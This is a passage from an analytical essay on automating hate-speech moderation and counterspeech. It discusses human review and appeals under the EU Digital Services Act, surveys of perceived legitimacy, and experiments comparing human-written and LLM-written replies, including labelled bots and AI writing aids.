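Comparable evidence from TikTok and YouTube is scarce. Tonneau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it shifted toward AI moderation, but the cuts don't show whether TikTok's moderation decisions got better or worse. They expect their findings on cost to apply to YouTube as well, since written hate there is similarly rare and current models can rank it. This would cover comments under a video. They caution that images and video may need a substantially different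 approach, and reviewers can't watch 100 clips an hour.

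## Is a human decision owed even if machines err less?

Meta reports that its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. Even if this were true of hate speech in every language, someone whose post a model removed could still object that nobody at the company had considered the post, explained the decision or taken responsibility for it. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't resolve this objection, because it isn't about whether the decision was correct.

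### An author, reasons and an appeal

The objection is most persuasive when reasonable people disagree about a post. If 40% of users find a removed post acceptable, the removal may not be an error. The person who posted it has lost to other people's interpretation of a rule they didn't write. It is fairer to ask someone to accept that decision if they know who is responsible for it and why it was made, and can contest it.

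When a gay user's post contains a reclaimed slur, a notice that it "violates our hate speech policy" gives the user nothing to dispute. It is more useful to tell them that nothing in the post showed them applying the word to themselves, because they can reply by pointing to their profile or earlier posts.

An LLM can write that notice, although its explanation may not describe what produced the decision. A company can take responsibility for its software without employing someone to approve each decision. An appeal is harder to automate. Running the same model again will tend to repeat its mistakes. A different model may catch some of them, but the user's complaint may be that whoever wrote the rule didn't anticipate their case. Someone then needs the authority to make an exception or change the rule.

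Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, cite six reasons legal scholars have identified for requiring a human: to correct errors, justify decisions, respect the dignity of the people affected, take the blame, help users deal with the system, and preserve jobs. They consider error correction, justification and help for users the most relevant to moderation. They reject the dignity argument because they don't believe it dignifies anyone to have a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at their post. That is a good objection to cursory review, but it doesn't apply when a reviewer reads the user's explanation and answers it.

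### Every decision, every complaint or only the rules?

People can't give that kind of attention to every decision. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. Spending five minutes on each would take about 97 million hours, or roughly 190,000 full-time staff. Many of the comments were presumably spam, but reviewing even a tenth of them would take 19,000 people.

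There are far fewer complaints. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 14 million hours. If the complaints arrived over two years, this would require around 3,400 full-time staff across all platforms, fewer than the 15,000 moderators Facebook alone had worldwide in 2024.

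Griffin and Stallman call human review of every contested decision impractical. Based on these figures, it appears affordable in the EU, at least for large companies. The estimate could be too low, because more users might complain if they expected a person to answer. Some cases also need much longer than five minutes.

A platform could instead limit people to writing the rules and checking the system. Griffin and Stallman prefer something close to this, in which policy experts examine representative samples of decisions and use what they find to improve the software. Suppose a model makes a million decisions, of which 5% are wrong. Experts who check a random 1,000 will find about 50 mistakes and can estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. They may also discover that the model keeps confusing news reports about extremists with propaganda, a pattern that a reviewer handling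 isolated complaints could easily miss.

But about 49,950 wrong decisions remain in place unless the platform reruns the corrected model on old cases or users can get the decisions reversed. Sampling informs the company without giving any particular user a hearing. Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose their whole account. They think these people should generally be able to talk to a human representative.

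The accountability argument therefore gives little support to human review of every first decision, but considerable support to human review of complaints. Reviewing complaints helps only the people who make them. Someone who doesn't understand the notice, or doubts that anyone will read a reply, is left with the automated decision.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to complain to a platform about its moderation decisions. The right covers removals, account suspensions, reduced visibility and decisions to leave a reported post up, so both the author of a post and a person it attacks may complain. The platform must reverse decisions that prove unjustified, give reasons for its answer and tell the user about other ways to seek redress. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified" staff must supervise decisions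 on complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

Article 20 doesn't prevent a platform from fully automating the original decision. How much a person must do on a complaint is less clear. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2025) reads the article as requiring a human case handler. Griffin and Stallman argue that staff may instead supervise the complaint system as a whole, because Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the Act, makes "systems" rather than individual complaints subject to human review. The EU's Copyright Directive, by contrast, explicitly makes decisions to remove uploads subject to human review, which offers some support for their reading.

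However, recitals aren't binding by themselves, and Article 20(6) refers to how platforms take "decisions". If a model rejects a complaint and no person looks at it, that decision seems to rest solely on automated means, even if staff later check a sample of others. Griffin and Stallman's reading is possible, but a cautious platform would have a person take some part in handling each complaint.

The phrase "appropriately qualified" also doesn't specify that a reviewer must know the slang in a post or the politics behind it. And because the review comes after the decision, a hateful post can reach most of its readers, or an argument can end, before anyone hears the complaint.

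### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million contested decisions, or nearly 50 million. The 30% doesn't measure their error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 100 users contest their removals, 30 of them wronged and 70 whose posts did break the rules, a perfect reviewer reverses 30% of the contested decisions. The platform's error rate is 5%, and 20 mistakes remain uncorrected.

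On a contested post, a second reviewer may reverse a decision because they hold a different opinion, without correcting any mistake. A complaint then achieves little unless that reviewer has new information or considers the user's reasons.

Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent body under Article 21 of the Act. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count 11 certified bodies, all currently free to users. Platforms bear the costs whoever wins, and the three argue that this fee structure rewards quantity over quality.

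One of these bodies, based in Dublin, published detailed results for April 2025 to March 2026 in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The table covers disputes in which its staff could see the content:

| Platform's decision | Disputes reviewed | Centre disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Left up reported hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Removed a post as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Left up content of any kind | Over 2,100 | 63% |
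| Removed content of any kind | 591 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

These disputes are even less typical than ordinary complaints, since few users go this far and organized groups submit many of the cases. The hate speech figures do show that trained reviewers often disagree with platforms about the platforms' own policies, which the Centre applies as its standard. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its decision.

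Most users got much less than that. In 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent it the content. These decisions count as wins, but nobody independent judged the posts. Decisions took 65 days on average and aren't binding. In May 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had removed harmful content after losing a dispute.

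The process has since grown, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 74% of those where it could review the content, but it still had poor information on whether platforms complied. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarizes an external study, published in November 2026, that also lists the implementation of decisions among five problem areas. An independent reviewer who can explain a decision but can't get the platform to carry it out only partly satisfies the accountability argument.

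### What users regard as legitimate

Users don't necessarily consider a decision more legitimate because a person made it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, surveyed 93 Facebook users in the United States about nine posts involving hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. They chose posts that had divided an earlier group of users. Each participant saw four decisions with randomly assigned outcomes, described as coming from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users.

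Participants answered five questions about each process, such as whether it was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers gave a score from 5 to 25. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher than the algorithm, too small a difference to rule out chance.

At the end, participants compared the four processes directly:

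| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

Many participants thought a single contractor would be biased or would serve the company's agenda. They also worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, which counts against the hope that panels of ordinary users will make moderation more acceptable. They valued expertise and group decisions more than simply having a person involved.

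Agreement with the outcome mattered more than any of this. Each step up a five-point scale of agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing the algorithm with experts did, and moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised it by about 7.4. When users are divided over a post, those who disagree with the decision are likely to be dissatisfied whoever makes it.

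The study is small, and it predates ChatGPT, so attitudes to AI may have changed. Participants were bystanders judging short descriptions, whereas someone who has lost an account may care much more about speaking to a person. The survey also didn't include the arrangement Article 20 provides for, an automated decision with some human involvement on appeal. Pan and colleagues recommend using experts sparingly, first to draft guidelines and then to hear the most controversial appeals.

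### When oversight becomes a formality

Requiring a person's approval can make a process look accountable without changing any decisions. Griffin and Stallman warn that overworked moderators will rubber-stamp automated decisions, partly because people tend to defer to software. The company can then cite human review in its defense, while moderators take the blame for decisions they had no time to consider.

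The reviewers are also often far from the communities concerned. Griffin and Stallman write that platforms largely outsource the work to lower-wage countries, and that moderators in richer countries are often migrants with few other options. They describe the work as fast, poorly paid and closely monitored. In 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, cited reports of moderators earning as little as $6 a day. These reviewers may have no connection with a post's author or the group it attacks, and no power to question the policy.

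Human review also harms the reviewers. EFF wrote in July 2026 that moderators view horrific material, often with devastating consequences for their mental health. Better triage can make this worse by concentrating the abuse. Based on figures from Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter audit, someone who read 800 tweets a day would see about two hateful ones if the tweets were chosen at random, but about 36, along with many that were merely offensive, if they were the highest-ranked.

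Defenders of human review can reply that these are objections to poor working conditions, not to human review itself. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each complaint handles 96 in an eight-hour day instead of 800, and has time to read the user's explanation. Griffin and Stallman themselves want a smaller, better-trained and better-paid workforce. A regulator could test whether reviewers actually examine complaints by adding some about decisions known to be wrong. If reviewers reversed only ten out of 100 of these, their approval of other decisions would be very weak evidence that those decisions were right.

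Better jobs cost money, though, and the Act does almost nothing to require them. Automation doesn't entirely remove the harm either, since EFF points out that the people who train the models face similar conditions. A platform that replaces its reviewers may only move the work to annotators. These objections rule out requiring that a person merely approve each decision, but they don't show that a user with a serious complaint should have to accept a model's answer.

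### The Oversight Board and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Two organizations that have followed moderation for years accept that automation will continue, but differ on where people must decide. One is the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. When Meta announced its new AI systems in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, improved moderation in neglected languages and less harm to reviewers. They also warned, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and that LLMs might decide what people can say without putting human rights at the core. They called for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating.

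On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance for all companies. It asked the public how LLMs compare with existing systems, when they should pass cases to people, and how appeals and audits should work. It has therefore not committed to a human decision in every case, or even on every appeal. The Board's point that human moderators also need oversight is sound, though an oversight body has an obvious interest in recommending it.

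In 2019, EFF argued that platforms couldn't rely on automation to do moderators' work. By July 2026 it regarded automation as permanent and asked under what conditions companies should use it. Its recommendations, in the second part of its series, include using automation to help moderators rather than replace them, auditing systems for bias, letting users add context when they appeal, and having human moderators decide those appeals promptly. The last recommendation goes further than Griffin and Stallman's reading of Article 20, which would let a model decide many complaints under general supervision.

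Much of EFF's case concerns accuracy, especially in languages with little training data, so better models could weaken its objection to replacing moderators. Its demand for human appeals is easier to defend on grounds of accountability, as long as moderators have time to consider the user's reasons and the power to act on them.

An appeal to a human may still not help someone who objects to the rule itself. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions. If a Facebook user reported a post that called gay people mentally ill, the Centre might have to accept Meta's decision to leave it up, because Meta's policy permits such claims. The Oversight Board can recommend a policy change, but Meta decides whether to make it.

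## Does it matter whether a person or a machine answers hate speech?

Automating counterspeech is appealing partly because a mistaken reply does less harm than a mistaken removal, and partly because few people write replies themselves. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which only a quarter of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. A machine would therefore often be replying where no person would have.

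### Author, target and onlookers

A reply to hate speech can aim to discourage its author, support its target or influence onlookers, and these aims can conflict. A reply that sympathizes with the author's anger may win the author over but hurt the target, and a reply that draws more abuse from the author may still lead onlookers to withdraw their support for the author. The field experiments below measured what authors and onlookers did, but not whether targets felt better.

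### Replies from accounts run by researchers

In 2021, a team led by Dominik Hangartner published an influential experiment conducted on Twitter. According to the University of Zurich, the researchers used machine learning to find 1,350 English-speaking users who had posted racist or xenophobic content. They randomly assigned these users to a control group or to receive replies that appealed to empathy, used humor or warned of consequences. The replies appealing to empathy reduced xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, and increased deletions of earlier ones by 0.2 standard deviations. Humor and warnings had no consistent effect.

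Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested different ways of appealing to empathy on 2,102 Twitter users in the winter of 2021–22. They replied to xenophobic tweets from invented accounts that they ran by hand. Some replies asked the author to imagine reading the tweet as, say, an Asian American. Others asked the author to remember being attacked online, or described how such tweets had hurt a friend from the targeted group. A fourth kind simply expressed disapproval. The table combines the three kinds that encouraged authors to take another perspective:

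| | No reply | Disapproval | Another perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Xenophobic share of the author's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The most reliable result is the effect on deletions, which was 0.14 standard deviations, or one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The drop in likes was no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The drop in later xenophobic tweets was not significant either, even though their share halved, probably because most users posted so few.

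Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, which could have exaggerated the effect on onlookers. But the extra deletions alone would have lowered the average number of likes only from 1.98 to about 1.90, unless the deleted tweets were unusually popular. If the drop in likes is real, most of it probably came from onlookers giving fewer likes.

People who had posted xenophobic messages gave little sign in their answers that the researchers' replies had helped. Of 418 answers, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied, and the rest were neutral. Someone who judged the replies by the arguments that followed would have concluded that the replies had failed.

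Studies of ordinary users' replies to hate speech disagree about whether politeness helps. Lee (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, describes a study in which polite replies did little to reduce people's activity in hateful forums, and only hostile ones changed their behavior. By contrast, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that the least hate followed replies that stated a plain opinion without insults. In both cases, people may have chosen different kinds of reply for different posts, so it is hard to tell whether the replies caused the differences in what followed.

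### Replies written by software

In an early test of automated replies, before modern LLMs, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021, *Artificial intelligence against hate*) disguised a bot as a male Reddit user and had it answer personal attacks in two forums. The bot assembled its replies from stock phrases and waited three to six minutes before posting, to seem human. Among the 454 users it answered, the share of comments that attacked someone fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after appeals to general norms, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after appeals to empathy. The share stayed at about 2% among 437 users of other forums, who got no reply.

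Personal attacks are not always hate speech. The researchers also did not assign users to the two groups at random. The bot replied just after an attack, but the researchers split each control user's comments into "before" and "after" at a random moment. People tend to return to their usual behavior after an unusually bad moment, so some of the improvement might have happened without a reply.

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, focused on onlookers. They used GPT-4 to answer hateful Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees, drawing on news articles they had checked. After human reviewers approved the replies, they posted 753 of them and left another 729 hateful tweets unanswered. They measured engagement as:

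engagement = new likes / new views

On original hateful tweets with at least ten new views, engagement was 23% lower when GPT-4 had replied (2.7 likes per 100 views instead of 3.5). This was the only clear effect among four overlapping comparisons. With a minimum of 100 views, the difference shrank to 8% and could have been due to chance. When the hateful tweet was itself a reply, engagement was 8% higher with the ten-view minimum and 16% lower with the 100-view minimum, but neither difference was significant.

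Even the 23% is less certain than it looks. The researchers' main test checked only for a fall in engagement and gave a p-value of 0.027. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second test gave a stronger result but did not account for random variation among the tweets that received replies.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) compare human and machine writing most directly, in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. In the summer of 2024, they randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hate on X to five groups. Two groups received generic replies written by human experts, and two received replies that Meta's LLM Llama 3 had tailored to their posts. In each pair, one group's replies appealed to empathy and the other's warned of consequences. The fifth group received no reply.

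| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The generic warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per user, or 11%, compared with no reply. Tailored warnings didn't significantly reduce hateful posts and did worse than generic ones. Compared with no reply, tailored empathy made people less likely to delete their posts. It also led to more toxic language than generic empathy did.

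These results need some caution because the researchers made 18 main comparisons. Four were significant, but about one would look significant by chance even if no reply had any effect. The difference between the two kinds of warning was also no longer significant when the researchers allowed effects to vary between paying and nonpaying users of X. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that tailored replies from Llama 3 reduced hate, but weaker evidence that they increased it.

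### Why the results conflict

Podolak and colleagues measured onlookers' likes, while Bär and colleagues measured the behavior of the people who posted the hate speech. Both findings could be right, because a reply that fails to persuade the poster may still discourage other people from liking the post.

The results for empathy are harder to reconcile. Appeals to empathy increased deletions in the two experiments from 2021 and 2025, but Bär and colleagues found fewer deletions, even when people wrote the replies. Their generic messages were based on those of Hangartner's team, so the wording probably doesn't explain much of the difference. They suggest that X had become more hostile since the earlier research and that its users faced fewer consequences. Because similar human-written replies had opposite results on the same platform a few years apart, comparing a human-written reply in one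 experiment with a machine-written reply in another provides very little evidence about the effect of authorship.

Bär and colleagues also suggest that people recognized the tailored replies as AI-generated and reacted badly. Their survey of 500 people casts doubt on this, at least for warnings, because participants recognized human and LLM warnings equally well. The tailoring itself may have been the problem, since a reply that repeats the details of someone's post may seem more intrusive than a standard warning, whoever writes it.

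Newer models write better than Llama 3 and GPT-4, but better writing may not be enough. Bär and colleagues noticed no difference in quality between GPT-4's replies and Llama 3's. Longer conversations may not be enough either. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), researchers invited 893 Reddit users who had recently posted toxic content to talk with AI chatbots. Many engaged in good faith, and some expressed remorse, but their toxic behavior over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

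### Replies tailored to the author

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to tailor replies by comparing 36 versions of a system based on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Some versions received earlier messages from the conversation, previous comments by the person they were answering, or a summary of that person's writing style. Others had extra training on Reddit conversations or existing counterspeech. Each version answered the same 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, and about 4,800 online workers rated a selection of replies from seven versions.

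The version given both the conversation and ten of the author's earlier comments did best overall. Raters who saw only the toxic comment and the reply found its replies more suitable than the basic model's and more likely to persuade the author. When another group of raters also saw the context, the version given only the conversation was the one that significantly improved perceived persuasiveness.

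Extra training usually made the replies worse, although raters found them more human. One retrained version received the same context as the best version, but 91% of its replies did not address the author's conduct, and 9% were toxic. The model had learned to sound like a Reddit user, and Reddit users often join an argument without trying to calm it. Making replies seem more human is therefore a poor goal by itself.

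These ratings can't settle the disagreement with Bär and colleagues. The workers agreed very little about which replies were better, and they were guessing how a reply would affect somebody else. A reply that seems persuasive to someone who already opposes hate speech may only annoy the person who posted the hate speech. Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts* (2019) noted the same limitation in earlier research, in which workers preferred human-written replies to machine-written ones more than two-thirds of the time.

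### The same words from a person and a machine

None of these field experiments isolates the effect of authorship. Bär and colleagues changed the writer and the tailoring together, and posted every reply from accounts that looked human. Podolak and colleagues compared a machine's reply with no reply. "Human or machine" also combines two questions, namely who wrote the words and who readers think wrote them. An experiment could separate these by using four groups:

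| | Readers think a person wrote it | Readers think AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label |
| **An LLM wrote it** | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |

Comparing two cells in the same row would show the effect of the label, since the words stay the same, and comparing two in the same column would show the effect of the text. The human writers and the LLM would need the same instructions and information about the post, so that differences in tailoring didn't affect the comparison.

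Such an experiment would have to be large. If human replies raise deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%, as in the study by Gennaro and colleagues, and an AI label halves that increase, researchers would need about 3,500 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would then be larger than any of these experiments was in total.

Research on other subjects suggests that labeling a message as AI-written or human-written may matter less than people expect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages labeled as AI-written, labeled as human-written or not labeled. About 95% believed the AI label and 89% believed the human one, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. Among people who believed the label, messages labeled as AI-written were slightly less persuasive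 than those labeled as human-written, but the difference just missed significance. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* compared human and AI sources with a control group. According to its full title, chatbots reduce these beliefs "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

People who read a persuasive message have less reason to resent its source than people who have just been told off. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) varied whether Reddit accounts appeared to be human or bots, but the accounts gave users awards rather than criticism. A similar experiment with counterspeech would be more informative.

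Readers often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote an unlabeled message. In the study of labels, 39% of people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. According to Tempska in *AI Policy and Practice*, the bot that Bilewicz and colleagues used went by the name James Walker and wasn't exposed for eight months. But Cima and colleagues cite research in which people could tell AI counterspeech from human counterspeech, partly by how polite and specific it was.

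A platform that wants to use bots openly can't rely on results from studies that disguised them. People also get angry when they discover undisclosed bots. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that Reddit condemned University of Zurich researchers who had secretly used AI bots to study persuasion.

### An openly labeled bot

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied how onlookers react when they know that a bot is replying to hate speech. Through the Chinese app WeChat, they recruited 52 young people, nearly all university students, who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent about it. On an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, each participant read eight hateful posts. Each post was followed by a reply written by GPT-5 and posted under the name "Civilbot", which the site identified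 as its own moderation bot.

Participants found Civilbot fairly credible (3.3 out of 5) but gave it only 2.8 for the strength of its reasons. They preferred replies that used facts and arguments to replies that expressed emotion. Their confidence in answering hate and their willingness to take part barely changed. In interviews, they described four different effects:

| | The onlooker joins in | The onlooker stays out |
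|---|---|---|
| **Civilbot replies well** | It supplies an argument to build on | It has already done the job |
| **Civilbot replies badly** | Someone needs to correct it | If AI can't answer this, the onlooker can't either |

A good automated reply can therefore reduce the number of people who speak up. This may be fine if the aim is an objection under every hateful post, and some participants were relieved that they could "like" the bot's reply without having to argue. But it is a problem if the community is meant to defend its own standards. *Sanctioning hate* found in an experiment that people who see counterspeech can become more likely to object themselves, so a bot that replies in someone's place may also stop that person from encouraging others.

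The study had no group that saw the same replies under a human name, so most of its results can't be attributed to the machine. One complaint clearly was about the machine, though, because some participants found "I stand with" a targeted group hollow when it came from a bot, which can't stand with anyone. The same problem applies to a message that Gennaro and colleagues tested, in which the writer says that tweets like the one being answered have hurt a friend. This is testimony if the writer has such a friend, but if the writer is a bot or an account that researchers invented, it is false, and the person who posted the hateful tweet has a good reason to dismiss it on finding out.

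This is a stronger argument for human authors than the claim that machines write badly. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, a study of replies to vaccine-skeptical posts, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that replacing human voices risks weakening what gives counterspeech its moral and civic force. But the argument covers only some kinds of reply. A bot can honestly correct a false crime statistic, because that doesn't take a friend or a conscience. The argument does apply to expressing solidarity or describing one's own experience, which require a person. Readers from the targeted group may have the most to contribute there, although Ping and colleagues found that the experience of replying varied considerably with the topic.

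### Deciding which posts to answer

People disagree about what is hateful, and this affects counterspeech mainly in the choice of which posts to answer. Some participants in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study felt that Civilbot was attacking people who had only shared a mildly hostile opinion. The person who wrote a contested post may see nothing hateful in it, and will probably take "this is hate speech" as an unfair accusation. Obermaier and colleagues note that the sender, the target and an onlooker can judge the same post differently. A reply that comforts the target may therefore look unprovoked to everyone else.

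People can avoid this problem by speaking only for themselves, as in "I found this hurtful". An official bot can't do this as easily. Some participants saw Civilbot as the voice of the community's norms, and one thought most people would accept its judgment because they wouldn't argue with a robot. If such a bot answers every post above some threshold, its replies start to resemble verdicts, and they too are open to the objection that automation imposes one view.

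An automatic system also mistakes harmless comments for hate speech. The classifier in the first section's example had a precision of only 19%, so a bot that answered every tweet the classifier flagged would mostly scold people who hadn't posted hate. The software that Bilewicz and colleagues used was much more precise, at 93%, but about one in 14 of its replies would still have gone to a comment that attacked nobody. Tempska warns that replying to harmless comments would have angered users and quickly exposed the bot.

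In most of the experiments, people prevented these mistakes before a reply went out:

| Experiment | Who wrote the replies | Who chose the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Software, from stock phrases | Software |
| Gennaro and colleagues | People | Researchers, with help from a classifier |
| Podolak and colleagues | GPT-4 | A classifier, then human reviewers |
| Bär and colleagues | People or Llama 3 | Researchers, after a keyword search |

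Reviewers in a study by Podolak and colleagues rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 wrote. Without this review, nearly one reply in five would have gone to someone whose tweet wasn't hateful, which was the main reason for 238 of the rejections. Other rejected replies were off-topic or controversial, or contained invented facts. Newer models should make fewer of these errors, but they can't remove disagreement about whether borderline posts are hateful.

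Choosing the posts also costs far more than having a model write the replies. Podolak and colleagues paid about $0.05 per GPT-4 reply in 2023. At the wage and reading speed assumed earlier for the Twitter audit, finding each hateful tweet among the highest-ranked tweets costs about $4.40, even with only one reader per tweet. A group with little money for staff may therefore get more from having people choose which posts to answer than from having them write every reply.

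## Does AI help people to write their own replies?

Someone who sees hate speech can write a reply with an AI tool and post it in their own name. This could make replying easier while keeping the solidarity and first-hand experience that a bot can't offer. That depends on what stops people from replying now and on how much of the reply is still their own.

### Why people stay silent

Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, interviewed ten activists in countries including Ethiopia, France and the United States who had answered hate speech regularly for two to ten years. They also surveyed 342 online workers, nearly all in the United States. About 70% of them had reacted against hate speech at least once, even if only with a dislike, but just 8% did so frequently. The 330 who had seen hate speech could select several reasons for not responding. The last column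 lists help that might address each reason.

| Reason for not responding | Share | Possible help |
|---|---|---|
| It wouldn't have an impact | 73% | Finding threads that people are still reading |
| Fear of angry or threatening answers | 31% | Filtering abusive answers |
| Didn't know what to say | 22% | Facts and ideas |
| Not enough time | 21% | Quick drafts |
| Didn't know how to say it | 17% | Help with wording |

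A writing tool mainly helps people who don't know what to say or how to say it. They made up between 22% and 39% of respondents, depending on how many chose both reasons. Far more people doubted, with some reason, that a reply would achieve anything. In the Twitter experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, it took about 28 replies to get one extra deletion. But people can also reply for reasons other than changing the author's behaviour. One activist found it rewarding to have helped somebody the comments had upset.

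Survey respondents were most interested in factual support, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful. The activists mainly wanted software to find posts worth answering, which took one of them up to two hours, and preferred to do the rest themselves. Some survey respondents would have handed over the whole job, including posting, so that any abuse in return would go to the software.

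Both groups worried about authenticity. One activist said that a reply "loses all credibility" once people realize a bot wrote it. A survey respondent didn't want AI involved in something so close to their own morality. Another respondent liked that they could blame the AI if a reply caused trouble, which would defeat the purpose of having a person answer for it. One activist compared AI replies to online petitions, which have become so common that signing one gives people a false sense of having contributed. The doubts about what models can do may be out of date, since these conversations took place in 2023, but better models won't settle whether a reply is sincere.

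### Lessons first, then a draft

CounterQuill, a writing tool mentioned in the first section, tries to keep users involved by making them do much of the thinking. Before finishing its design, Ding, Ping and colleagues (*CounterQuill*, 2024) asked people whether they would use AI to write counterspeech. The 162 who had used ChatGPT were lukewarm, averaging 2.46 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Some said the result wouldn't be their own opinion.

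The tool has three stages:

1. The user reads short lessons on open and disguised hate speech and on replies that appeal to empathy, then takes a four-question quiz.
2. The user highlights the words in a post that identify the target and the words that demean them. In one example, the author of the post feels unsafe after seeing a Black man jogging nearby, and "feel unsafe" is the demeaning part. The user then writes down what stereotype the post relies on and how a member of the group might feel. An LLM comments on the answers and suggests ways to reply.
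3. The user's answers become the first draft. The user edits it and can select any passage for a grammar check, a more empathetic tone or a rewrite.

In the second stage, the software compares the user's highlights with an answer the developers set in advance. Most participants found the corrections helpful. But people often disagree about what is hateful, so users also learn the developers' reading of the post.

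Ding and colleagues had 20 people write one reply with CounterQuill and another with ChatGPT. Half started with each tool, and both tools used the same model, GPT-3.5. Participants rated the experience from 1 to 7:

| | ChatGPT | CounterQuill |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in identifying hate speech | 4.18 | 6.24 |
| Confidence in writing counterspeech | 3.29 | 6.18 |
| Satisfaction with the reply | 4.00 | 6.47 |
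| Willingness to share it online | 3.53 | 6.29 |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |

Most of the averages don't fit 20 participants, because 20 whole-number ratings always average to a multiple of 0.05. All of the averages fit 17 participants, so three people's ratings are probably missing.

Ding and colleagues didn't measure ownership directly. They treat satisfaction and willingness to share as signs of it, although people may happily post something they don't feel they wrote. The interviews are better evidence. Participants liked being able to keep most of their draft and have the AI rework a sentence or two, and one described the result as a joint creation. One participant said they wouldn't use any of ten replies ChatGPT offered because they were "too AI-like".

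Because both tools used the same model, the difference came from how people worked with it. Most of that difference could still have come from the lessons, and a short course followed by ChatGPT might have worked as well. Nobody wrote a reply without AI, so the experiment can't show that either tool was better than none. The participants had all answered hate speech before, so the results are weak evidence about people who stay silent. They may also have wanted to please the researchers, who had built CounterQuill. Ding and colleagues say participants were 78% more likely to publish their reply with CounterQuill, but nobody published anything, and the figure is the ratio of two average ratings.

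### Three drafts and an angry user

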